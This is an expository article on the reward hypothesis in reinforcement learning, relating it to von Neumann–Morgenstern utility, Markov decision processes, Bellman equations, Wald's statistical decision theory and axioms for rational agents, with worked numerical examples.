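# The Reward Hypothesis and Expected-Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning

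## Utility, reward and the reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a number it receives repeatedly, called the reward. The designer chooses the rewards. A chess program might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, while a robot in a maze might get −1 for each step it takes before it finds the way out. Learning moves the agent's behaviour towards a higher expected total, which is the average total over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

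Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, had a similar rule much earlier. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) traces it to Daniel Bernoulli, who in the eighteenth century explained people's caution in a game of chance by supposing that each further coin is worth a little less to them, and that they maximize expected worth rather than expected money. Two centuries later, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (vNM) proved which preferences fit a rule of that kind. The reward hypothesis, which goes back to Richard Sutton, is the claim that maximizing expected return, the reinforcement-learning version of the rule, can express every goal. Whether it can depends on what counts as a goal, and the vNM theorem is the natural starting point because its notion of a goal is precise enough to test.

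### Preferences, lotteries and utility

A dispatcher sends a robot out with a parcel and would like the parcel to arrive on time rather than late, and late rather than get lost. A preference relation is the full set of such comparisons. The expression $x \succsim y$ means that the dispatcher likes $x$ at least as much as $y$, and $x \sim y$ means that the dispatcher is indifferent, meaning that $x \succsim y$ and $y \succsim x$ both hold.

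A ranking of outcomes is not enough to guide choices under uncertainty. Suppose a parcel will certainly be late if it takes one route, and is equally likely to arrive on time or be lost if it takes another. Ranking on time above late and late above lost does not settle which route is better because, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, a ranking contains no information about *how much* better one outcome is than another. We therefore ask for preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The lottery $pA + (1-p)B$ leads to $A$ with probability $p$ and to $B$ otherwise; the plus sign does not mean that outcomes are added together. $A$ and $B$ may themselves be lotteries, in which case we multiply the probabilities through and consider only the final probability of each outcome.

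The vNM axioms are four conditions on preferences over lotteries. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give them in roughly this form, for all lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$:

- Completeness: $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both. The dispatcher can compare any two lotteries, though the verdict may be indifference.
- Transitivity: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. Preferences do not run in a circle.
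- Independence: for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ if and only if $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.
- Continuity: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then there is a $p$ from 0 to 1 for which $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$. Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the middle one.

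Completeness is a stronger requirement than it seems, because it rules out having no judgement between two options. Bowling and colleagues contrast this with indifference, such as between an apple and a banana, which is a judgement. Some philosophers describe the choice between justice and mercy as one where we have no judgement at all. Independence has historically met the most suspicion of the axioms. Bowling and colleagues illustrate it with two coins of the same weight. One gives an apple on heads, the other gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer to flip the apple coin, whatever the weight. One can picture the coin already lying under a cup. If it shows tails, the choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, the choice is between an apple and a banana.

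The continuity axiom excludes infinitely bad outcomes. A dispatcher who would rather have every parcel late than accept any chance of losing one, even one in a billion, violates the axiom because no probability of loss would make the dispatcher indifferent between the two options.

The theorem then runs as follows. A preference relation over lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ such that

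$$A \succsim B \iff u(A) \ge u(B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad u\Big(\sum_i p_i x_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i).$$

So there is a utility function $u$ that assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected value of $u$ ranks lotteries exactly as the preferences do. This function is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means any other function whose expectation gives the same ranking has the form $a\,u + b$ with $a > 0$.

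With three outcomes, we can construct the utility function by asking one question. We assign utility 1 to the best outcome (on time) and 0 to the worst (lost). We then ask the dispatcher what probability $p$ of arriving on time, with the parcel otherwise lost, would make the gamble exactly as good as a parcel that is certainly late. Continuity guarantees that such a $p$ exists. If $p$ is 0.7, the utility of late is 0.7. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh build a utility for four outcomes in the same way, with two break-even probabilities, and note that the proofs of the theorem also use this method.

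Every other comparison can be calculated from these three numbers. Let lottery $A$ be a 60% chance of on time and a 40% chance of lost, and let $B$ be 20% on time, 50% late and 30% lost. Their expected utilities are 0.6 and $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.55$, so the dispatcher should prefer $A$. The same preference follows from the axioms alone. By independence, we can replace "late" in $B$ with the gamble that the dispatcher finds equally good. $B$ then becomes a 55% chance of on time and a 45% chance of lost, which is clearly worse than $A$.

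The end points 1 and 0 were arbitrary. Multiplying the three utilities by 100 and subtracting 20 gives 80, 50 and −20; the lotteries now score 40 and 35, and $A$ still wins. Saying "on time is worth 1.6 times as much as late" is therefore meaningless, since the ratio changes with the scale. Ratios of *differences* stay the same, so late lies 70% of the way up from lost to on time on either scale. A nonlinear transformation can reverse preferences between lotteries even if it keeps the order of the outcomes. For example, squaring the original utilities lowers late to 0.49, so a certain late parcel now loses to a 60% chance of an on-time one, contrary to the dispatcher's stated preference.

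The preferences come first, and the utility function is, in Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's word, an encoding of them. The theorem does not imply that the dispatcher computes expected utilities or even knows what they are.

### States, policies and returns

A reinforcement-learning agent acts many times, so its actions produce a sequence of events rather than a single outcome. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

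The robot's errand can be modeled as a very small MDP. From the depot, the robot can take the street, which is safe but slow, or cut through a yard with a ditch.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| depot | street | corner | 1 | 0 |
| depot | yard | customer | 0.8 | 10 |
| depot | yard | ditch | 0.2 | 0 |
| corner | go on | customer | 1 | 10 |

The errand ends at the customer or in the ditch. A history is the sequence of observations and actions up to some time, such as "depot, street, corner, go on". A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each situation. Here the only real decision is at the depot, so "always take the yard" and "toss a coin" are both policies.

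The return is the sum of the rewards along a history, usually with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the multiplier that each step puts on everything after it, so a history with rewards $r_1, r_2, r_3, \dots$ has the return

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.7$. The robot receives a reward of 10 immediately if it gets across the yard. If it takes the street, it receives 10 one step later, for a return of 7. It receives nothing if it ends up in the ditch. The three possible returns, 10, 7 and 0, are ten times the dispatcher's utilities for on time, late and lost. The expected return is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ for the yard, 7 for the street and 7.5 for the coin-tossing policy. Maximizing expected return here is therefore the same as maximizing the dispatcher's expected utility.

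With $\gamma = 0.9$, the street returns 9 and beats the yard. A designer who chose 0.9 out of habit would be training the robot for a different dispatcher, one who prefers a certain late parcel to anything less than a 90% chance of an on-time one. In this example, the discount factor and the rewards together define the goal.

The reward in the table is a Markov reward, meaning that it depends only on the latest transition. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the term for rewards on a state, on a state and action, or on a state, action and next state. If the dispatcher wants to reward a delivery only when the robot scanned the parcel before it left, the reward is not Markov unless the state includes a record of the scan, because the last step from the corner to the customer is the same transition with or without a scan. Abel and colleagues concentrate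 on Markov rewards because they are standard in the field and fit the ordinary idea of what a state of affairs is immediately worth. They also note that a reward that may depend on the entire history is hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length.

That growth also separates reward from utility. A policy and its environment together produce a lottery over histories (the yard policy gives an 80% chance of one history and a 20% chance of another), so the vNM theorem applies directly to histories. But it assigns a utility to each complete history without relating these utilities to one another. If four different transitions are possible at every step, there are over a million histories of ten steps. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add that an agent with arbitrary vNM preferences would in general have to consult its whole past before every decision.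 A Markov reward replaces the million utilities with one number per transition. The four vNM axioms are not enough to justify this simplification, and Bowling and colleagues need a fifth, temporal γ-indifference, to obtain it.

### Sutton's hypothesis

According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can always be "well thought of" as maximizing the expected "cumulative sum" of a "received scalar signal (reward)". A scalar is a single number, rather than a list of separate scores for, say, speed and safety. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* and most of the papers that quote the statement date it to 2004. Sutton and Andrew Barto printed it almost unchanged in the 2018 edition of their reinforcement learning textbook to introduce the idea of a reward signal, and their notes credit the computer scientist Michael Littman with suggesting it. Littman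 also gave a lecture on it for an online course. *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), a set of McGill University slides, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a lecture by Abel and Herrmann for Edinburgh students, both credit the sentence to Sutton (2004) and Littman (2017) together.

As it stands the sentence is too loose to prove or refute. Bowling and colleagues go through it phrase by phrase and fix a meaning for each:

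- "Goals and purposes" become a preference relation over lotteries of finite histories. It makes no mention of any environment. The environment only limits which histories can happen.
- The "cumulative sum" becomes a return in which the discount factor may differ from one transition to another. This covers tasks that end, tasks that go on for ever with a constant discount, and tasks where the average reward per step is what counts.
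- "Received" has two readings. The agent may be able to compute the reward from its own observations, or somebody outside may supply it. In the second case the preferences belong to a designer, who may see things that the agent does not.
- "Well thought of" means that a reward and a discount exist under which one policy does at least as well as another exactly when the goal ranks it at least as high.

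The requirement in the last item is strong because it covers the policy ordering, which ranks all policies, and not only the best policy. Abel and colleagues motivate this requirement with a well-known grid world that has a goal square and a fire square. If the task is only "reach the goal as fast as possible", it does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that stands still at the start, since both fail. Most designers would much prefer the second. However, a designer who is sure of getting the best policy may not care how the rest rank, and could accept a weaker reading of the hypothesis.

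The word "reward" can mislead because it suggests pleasure. Taha reports a 2023 public discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas on whether the hypothesis fits human beings. In Taha's account, pleasure and pain often accompany reward but can differ from it, as when an athlete endures painful training for a later goal. Sutton and Haas did not agree on exactly how pleasure and pain relate to reward.

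In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) think that the reward hypothesis began as a way to organize thinking about goals, much as the expected utility hypothesis had before it, and that researchers now often presuppose it. They compare its role to that of the Church–Turing thesis in computer science, the assumption that a simple idealized machine can carry out any possible computation. Bowling and colleagues pair the hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. If McCarthy was right and every goal can be expressed as maximizing expected reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building artificial intelligence.

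Silver and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that the many abilities that make up intelligence, in a squirrel or a machine, all serve the maximization of reward. Their hypothesis concerns where intelligence comes from, whereas Sutton's concerns only whether a reward can express a given goal, so one could accept either and doubt the other.

### Three questions in one sentence

Saying that an agent "maximizes reward" can mean that some reward expresses the goal, that the training procedure maximizes the expectation of that reward, or that the trained agent itself aims at it. The reward hypothesis directly concerns only the first claim, but its wording ("goals", "maximization", "received") makes the three easy to confuse. The following sections discuss them in this order.

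Whether a reward expresses the goal is a question about the designer. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who responds only to reward. They separate the task itself from how Alice conveys it to Bob, and treat reward as a way to convey it. Alice may know the environment in every detail while Bob has to learn about it by interaction, and there may be tasks that she can describe in English but cannot express as numbers on transitions. Even with a proof that the right reward exists, she would still have to find it. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark by Littman and co-workers about the difficulty of "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall".

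The question about training arises even when the reward is exactly right. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite a passage in which Sutton and Barto warn that an agent whose goal is to maximize reward may never achieve it, and that the point is only that it keeps trying to get more. In the errand example, suppose the robot starts with an estimate of 0 for both routes, always chooses the route with the higher estimate, and happens to try the street first. With $\gamma = 0.7$ it gets a return of 7, which is more than 0, so it takes the street forever, although the yard would bring it 8 on average. Designers also add rewards that help the agent learn but were never part of the task, which Abel and colleagues, following earlier work, call "bread crumbs". A procedure that maximizes the sum of all the rewards may then be maximizing something other than the goal.

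Suppose finally that training went well and the robot takes the yard every time. This does not show that it aims to deliver parcels, because a robot that aimed only to be in the yard would behave the same way, and so would one with a fixed habit and no aim. To tell them apart, we have to change the circumstances. If the ditch widens until only three crossings in ten succeed, the yard is worth 3 and the street is still worth 7. A robot that aims to deliver parcels and knows about the ditch will then switch to the street, while the others will keep taking the yard. We cannot use the vNM theorem to tell them apart from the original behaviour, because the theorem assumes a complete set of preferences over lotteries, and one repeated choice reveals very few of those.

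## Choosing the objective: average loss on examples or expected return over time

Many machine-learning systems learn from examples with known answers, such as scans that doctors have already labelled, instead of from rewards. In this approach, called supervised learning, the designer wants a low average loss, where the loss is a number for how bad a wrong answer is. Average loss and expected return both derive from Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory.

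### Wald's decision functions

Wald brought estimation and hypothesis testing, which statisticians had treated as separate problems, into one framework. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, traces the framework to a 1939 paper that already contained all the main concepts, though not always under their later names.

Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, set the framework out as follows. A state $s$ is one way the world might be, so it is a complete hypothesis and not, as in an MDP, a position that the agent can leave. The decision maker does not know $s$ but observes data $\psi$, whose distribution depends on it. A decision function $\delta$, or rule, gives an action for every possible observation. The loss $L(s,d)$ is the cost of action $d$ in state $s$, and the risk of a rule is its expected loss in a given state, averaged over the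 data that might turn up:

$$R(s,\delta) = E_s\big[L(s,\delta(\psi))\big].$$

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a disease. Missing the disease costs 20, treating a healthy patient costs 1, and the right decision costs nothing. A test comes out positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. Four rules are possible:

| Rule | Risk if the patient is ill | Risk if the patient is healthy |
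|---|---|---|
| never treat | 20 | 0 |
| always treat | 0 | 1 |
| treat if positive | 2 | 0.1 |
| treat if negative | 18 | 0.9 |

Treating only the patients who test negative is worse in both states than treating only those who test positive. Wald calls such a rule inadmissible and discards it. None of the other three rules is better than another in both states, and Manski and Tetenov report that there is no consensus on how to choose among rules like these. A decision maker with a prior, meaning a probability for each state before seeing the data, can average each rule's risks over the two states. If 1% of patients are ill, the average risk is 0.2 for never treating, 0.99 for always treating and 0.119 for treating only those who test positive, so the last rule has the lowest average risk.

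For problems without a prior, Wald suggested the minimax criterion, which picks the rule whose worst risk is smallest. Here that rule is "always treat", with a worst risk of 1. The criterion can be seen as a game against an opponent who picks the state, and Wald (1949) used theorems about two-person games in *Statistical Decision Functions* to prove that minimax solutions exist under weak conditions. Leonard Savage thought the criterion too cautious and proposed minimizing the largest regret instead, where regret is the risk minus the loss of the best action in that state. The two criteria agree in this example because the best action has zero loss in either state.

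All of these criteria start from *mean* loss, but Manski and Tetenov see no compelling reason to use only the mean. They would also look at quantiles of the loss, such as the median. They conjecture that Wald's successors kept using the mean partly out of statistical habit and partly because of the vNM theorem. That theorem supports the mean only if the losses are utilities with the sign reversed. Averaging the doctor's 20 and 1 is therefore correct if the doctor got them by answering break-even questions like the dispatcher's, but it requires a further assumption if they are hospital bills.

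A decision maker with a prior can also choose an action after seeing the data. Of 1,000 patients, 10 are ill and 9 of these test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy ones. A positive result therefore raises the probability of disease from 1% to about 8%. If the probability is $p$, the expected loss is $20p$ without treatment and $1-p$ with it, so treatment is better when $20p > 1-p$, or when $p$ is above $1/21$ (about 4.8%). At 8%, the expected loss is 1.6 without treatment and 0.92 with it. After a negative result the probability is only about 0.1%, so the best rule is to treat only patients who test positive, as before.

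### From expected loss to the average on a sample

The doctor knew how accurate the test was and how common the disease is. A learning system usually has only past cases. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, describes its problem with three components. A generator draws cases $x$ independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. A supervisor attaches an answer $y$ to each case. A learning machine can implement any function $f(x,w)$ from some set, where $w$ stands for its adjustable parameters. The goal is to minimize the risk, which for Vapnik is the expected loss of a given function on a new case:

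$$R(w) = \int L\big(y, f(x,w)\big)\, dP(x,y).$$

Nobody can compute this integral, because $P$ is unknown. Empirical risk minimization replaces it with the average over the $n$ cases in the sample,

$$E(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i,w)\big),$$

and picks the $w$ that makes this average smallest.

For any single function fixed in advance, the average loss approaches the risk as the sample grows. But the procedure uses the sample to choose its function, so it favours functions that happen to do well on that sample. A function that returns the recorded label for every past patient and labels everyone else healthy has an average loss of zero, whatever its risk. For the procedure to work, Vapnik therefore requires uniform convergence, which means that the largest gap between average loss and risk, over all functions in the set, must shrink to zero as the sample grows.

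How fast it shrinks depends on how flexible the set is. Vapnik measures flexibility for yes-or-no functions by the VC dimension $h$, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the error rate of every function in the set exceeds its error rate on the sample by less than

$$\sqrt{\frac{h\,(\ln(2n/h)+1) - \ln \eta}{n}}.$$

A linear rule on ten measurements has $h = 11$. With 10,000 patients and $\eta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.10. With 100 patients it is about 0.68, which guarantees almost nothing. When the sample is small, Vapnik recommends minimizing the sum of the sample average and this bound, which favours simpler sets of functions. In tests on handwritten and printed postal codes, methods of this kind reduced one neural network's error from 5.1% to about 4%, and a version that fits a separate function around each case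 reduced it to 3.3%.

*An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) shows that three classical problems differ only in their loss. In classification, the loss is 1 for each wrong label. In regression, it is the squared distance between the prediction and the answer, so the best prediction is the mean answer for cases of that kind. In maximum likelihood estimation, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the data.

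None of these was designed with a particular user in mind. A classifier that minimizes the number of errors answers "ill" only when the probability of illness exceeds 50%, so it treats neither patients who test positive (8% likely to be ill) nor those who test negative (0.1%). It is right about 99% of patients, while treating everyone who tests positive is right about 90%. But per 1,000 patients, the classifier misses ten illnesses for a total loss of 200, compared with 119 for treating the positives. Manski (2026) makes the same point in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* about the choice between watching a patient and treating aggressively, where the best decision depends on how bad the illness is relative to the side effects.

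Training procedures often minimize a substitute for the number of errors, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves that number unchanged, so there is no slope to follow. The encyclopedia article *Empirical risk minimization* notes that practitioners therefore use a convex approximation such as the hinge loss. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and a score $f$ whose sign is the answer, the hinge loss is $\max(0, 1-yf)$, which decreases steadily as the score moves towards the right answer, until it reaches zero. A loss used because it is easier to minimize than the real one is called a surrogate.

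This surrogate has the same 50% cutoff. For a patient with an 8% chance of illness, a score of −1 (healthy) has an expected hinge loss of $0.08 \times 2 = 0.16$, and a score of +1 has $0.92 \times 2 = 1.84$. The designer can account for the user's costs in two ways. One is to count every ill patient in the sample twenty times, which changes the expected losses to 3.2 and 1.84, so +1 now has the lower loss. The other is to train with the logarithmic loss, which favors accurate probabilities, and then treat everyone whose predicted probability is above $1/21$. The second method keeps the prediction separate from the costs, so a hospital with different costs can use the same model with a different threshold.

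### When actions change what comes next

Vapnik's generator draws each case from the same distribution, regardless of the learning machine's earlier answers. In many decisions, though, what comes next depends on earlier choices. Suppose the doctor can order a second test for the patient whose probability of illness is 8%, and this test is as accurate as the first, with independent errors. To decide whether to order it, we work backwards from its result. If it is positive, treating is best. The patient is healthy and tests positive with probability $0.92 \times 0.1 = 0.092$, and treating a healthy patient costs 1. If it is negative, the probability of illness falls below 1% and waiting is best. The patient is ill and tests negative with probability $0.08 \times 0.1 = 0.008$, and leaving an ill patient untreated costs 20. Before adding the cost of the test, the expected cost is $0.092 + 0.16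 = 0.252$, compared with 0.92 for treating at once, so the doctor should order the test if it costs less than 0.668.

*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) studies the general form of this problem, in which the decision maker can at every stage either stop and act or pay for more data. Wald had worked on it during the Second World War. Coleman, in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, describes Wald's solution as closely related to dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem by working back from its later stages.

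The doctor's second test changes what the doctor knows but not the disease, whereas actions in an MDP can also change the state. Consider an agent in state A that can either work, which gives a reward of 1 and leaves it in A, or invest, which gives a reward of 0 and moves it to state B. State B gives a reward of 2 at every step forever. A rule that picks the action with the highest immediate reward will always choose to work. Records from agents that always work can't show the value of investing, because B never appears in them. This is what Manski calls an identification problem, which persists however large the sample gets, as opposed to statistical imprecision, which a larger sample reduces.

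### The Bellman equations

Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ starting from state $s$, which we call the value of $s$ under $\pi$. The return is the first reward plus the discounted return from the next step on:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma\,(r_2 + \gamma r_3 + \dots) = r_1 + \gamma G'.$$

Taking expectations on both sides gives $E[G] = E[r_1] + \gamma E[G']$. By the Markov assumption, once we know the next state $s'$, the expectation of $G'$ is $V^\pi(s')$, however the agent got there. Averaging over the actions that the policy might take and the states that might follow, we obtain the Bellman expectation equation:

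$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. There is one such equation for every state, and together they determine the values.

For the best policy, we do not need to compare all policies with one another. Whatever the agent does first, it can do no better afterwards than to behave optimally from the state it reaches. The best value $V^*$ therefore satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

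$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')\Big].$$

In the example, $V^*(B) = 2 + \gamma V^*(B)$, so $V^*(B) = 2/(1-\gamma)$. Investing at once is worth $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and always working is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, so investing at once is better when $\gamma > 0.5$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, B is worth 20, investing at once is worth 18 and always working is worth 10. Working for one more step before investing is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 18 = 17.2$, which is 0.8 less than investing at once.

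Value iteration solves the optimality equation by repetition. It starts with any guess, puts the guess into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess, and continues. Starting from zero with $\gamma = 0.9$, the example develops like this:

| Round | Work in A | Invest in A | New value of A | New value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 5.42 |
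| 4 | 4.078 | 4.878 | 4.878 | 6.878 |
| limit | 17.2 | 18 | 18 | 20 |

After $k$ rounds, the table contains the best return possible in $k$ steps. Working is still slightly better with two steps left, but investing is better with three or more.

The process converges because each round shrinks the error. Take two guesses $V$ and $W$ that differ by at most $e$ in any state. For a given action, the immediate reward is the same in both calculations and cancels, leaving $\gamma$ times an average of differences that are each at most $e$. The results for each action therefore differ by at most $\gamma e$. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap, since if every entry in a list moves by at most $\gamma e$, so does the largest entry. A round leaves the true $V^*$ unchanged, so setting $W = V^*$ shows that each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The same argument shows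 that there cannot be two solutions, because a round would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. In the table the largest error goes from 20 to 18, 16.2 and 14.58, and it falls below 0.01 after 73 rounds. With $\gamma = 1$ the argument fails, and in this example the value of B is infinite.

The derivation used the linearity of expectation twice, to separate the first reward from the rest and to replace the uncertain future with an average of the values of the next states. The vNM theorem gives this property to utilities over lotteries. Other summaries of a distribution, such as the median, do not have it. Suppose an agent gets 1 and stops with probability 0.4, and otherwise reaches a state C. In C it can take a safe 4 or gamble on 5 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting. An agent that maximizes the median will gamble in C, because the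 gamble's median is 5. At the start, however, the plan to gamble gives 0, 1 and 5 with probabilities 0.24, 0.4 and 0.36, so its median is 1, while the plan to play safe has a median of 4.

The best choice in C therefore belongs to a plan that is worse overall, so working backwards gives the wrong answer. Comparing means gives the same ranking at both points, with 4 against 3 in C and 2.8 against 2.2 from the start. Manski and Tetenov can use quantiles without this problem because their decision maker commits to an entire rule before seeing any data. An agent that decides step by step would likewise have to commit to a complete policy in advance, and give up the Bellman equations in their usual form.

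### The one-step case

Supervised learning is what remains if every episode ends after one action. Let the state be a patient's record $x$, drawn from a fixed distribution, let the action be the answer $f(x)$, and let the reward be minus the loss. There are no later rewards, so the discount factor plays no part, and the expected return is

$$E\big[-L(y, f(x))\big] = -R(f).$$

In a one-step problem where the reward is the negative loss, maximizing expected return is the same as minimizing the risk. Setting $\gamma = 0$ in a longer problem is not quite equivalent, because the agent ignores future rewards but its actions still determine which states it meets. The cases therefore no longer come from a fixed distribution.

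Two problems with the same objective can also give the learner different feedback. With a labelled example, the learner can calculate the loss for every possible answer, but a reward gives information only about the action taken. Similarly, a doctor who treats a patient may never find out whether the patient would have been well without treatment. A learner that receives only rewards must therefore sometimes try an action just to see what it does.

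### How much of decision theory survives

Decision theory's norm is to maximize expected utility. Supervised learning can follow it too, because risk in the one-step case is an expected loss, and a designer can choose a loss that reflects how much each error harms the user. So the argument that the norm survives in reinforcement learning, while supervised learning has replaced it with accuracy on examples, draws too sharp a contrast. Reinforcement learning extends the expectation to the later consequences of an action, but it leaves out two things that decision theorists consider essential.

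In reinforcement learning, the designer usually specifies the utility directly, as rewards and a discount factor, instead of deriving it from preferences. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, says that the reasons for using a discounted sum of rewards were historically practical, for example that it allows precise theorems. Richard Bellman's 1957 study of MDPs grew out of an equipment replacement problem. Pitis knew of no direct axiomatic justification for the MDP, with its fixed discount, as a general model of rationality.

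The objective also omits a prior. In Savage's theory, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, a rational person averages over everything they are uncertain about. The expected return in reinforcement learning is normally an expectation in the *true* environment, whose probabilities the agent does not know. In Wald's terms, the environment is the unknown state $s$, the learning algorithm is the rule $\delta$, and its expected return is the negative of its risk in that state. Two algorithms may each do better in some environments, and the objective does not determine which to prefer. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) treats the welfare function and the set of possible states as subjective inputs from the planner, and treats a prior over the states as one option alongside minimax criteria. Reinforcement learning is closer to this position than to Savage's.

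With finitely many states and under mild conditions, every admissible rule is the best rule for some prior. A designer who chooses a learning algorithm without specifying a prior may therefore still get behaviour that is best for a prior they never examined.

### Deriving the probabilities from the rewards

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, accept the rewards as given and ask whether a rational agent must have a prior. Their agent faces contracts. A contract $x = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$ pays $x_i$ if event $i$ happens, and some of the payments may be negative. The agent is rational if it meets four conditions:

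- It has a verdict on every contract: accept, reject, or willing to do either.
- It accepts $x$ exactly when it would reject $-x$, the other side of the same bet.
- If it accepts two contracts, it also accepts their sum and any positive multiples of them.
- It accepts every contract that cannot lose and does not accept one that is certain to lose.

With two events, an agent that accepts both $(1,-3)$ and $(-2,1)$ must accept their sum, $(-1,-2)$, which loses whichever event happens, so the conditions rule out accepting both. In general, they force the accepted contracts to fill one side of a plane through the origin (a line, if there are two events). The direction of the plane gives numbers $p_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1, and the agent accepts a contract if $\sum_i p_i x_i$ is positive and rejects it if the sum is negative. An agent willing to accept either $(1,-4)$ or its opposite, $(-1,4)$,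 acts as if the first event had a probability of 0.8.

The extension to many steps treats the choice of a policy as a single decision. Every history has a return, and these returns serve as the payments. A rational agent then behaves as if it had probabilities for its observations given its actions, and it maximizes the expected total reward under them. Sunehag and Hutter call the probabilities implicit because the agent could be a dog or a set of rules, and neither needs to represent them.

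The result depends heavily on the first condition, that the agent has a verdict on every contract, meaning every possible reward structure. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent with a single task may not need probabilities at all. Someone choosing between two equally good and equally cheap pizza companies only has to believe that one is on time more often. Most reinforcement-learning agents train on one reward function, so the theorem does not show that they have a probabilistic model of the world, even if they perform well.

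### Optimism in an unknown environment

An agent that meets the four conditions has a weight $w_\nu$ for each environment $\nu$ it considers possible, and follows the policy that maximizes $\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the choice of weights is partly arbitrary and can greatly change the outcome, and that finding the maximizing actions is usually too hard, even approximately. In practice, agents plan over a much shorter horizon than the designer cares about, such as one game of Pac-Man instead of a thousand. Over a single game, an agent rarely gains from trying something new.

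In one of their examples, six states lie in a row, and the agent starts at the left end and can move left or right. The reward is 0 at the left end and −1 in each of the four middle states. At the right end it is +1 in environment $\nu_1$ and −1 in environment $\nu_2$. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and that rewards come on arrival. In $\nu_1$, walking to the right end and staying there gives a return of about 3.1. In $\nu_2$, walking there, finding the penalty and coming back gives about −6.1. An agent that gives each environment a weight of one half expects a return of about −1.5 from the trip, so it stays at the left end, where it learns nothing that would change its weights. If $\nu_1$ is the true environment, the agent never gets the +1 reward.

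An optimistic agent follows the policy with the highest value in *any* environment that it still considers possible. Here it acts as though $\nu_1$ were true, because 3.1 is more than 0. It walks to the right end, where it either keeps collecting +1 or finds −1, in which case it rules out $\nu_1$ and returns home permanently. In both cases it eventually behaves optimally.

Sunehag and Hutter weaken the condition about the two sides of a bet so that this agent counts as rational. An agent that rejects $x$ must still accept $-x$, but it may also accept both. A bookmaker's customer who accepts both sides of several bets at once can face a guaranteed loss. A reinforcement-learning agent, however, takes its bets one at a time and often sees the outcome only if it has accepted the bet, so accepting can be useful for the information alone. The weaker conditions lead to a set of probability distributions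 instead of a single one, and the agent accepts a bet if its expected value is positive under at least one of them.

The guarantees are strongest if there are finitely many possible environments, all deterministic, and the true one is among them. The optimistic agent then acts optimally from some time on, given the situation it has reached. Its current hypothesis can be contradicted only finitely often. After the last contradiction, the agent receives the return its hypothesis predicted, which is at least as much as the best policy could get in the true environment. Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of steps at which the agent's value falls short of the best by more than $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 46 steps for each environment that might have to be ruled out.

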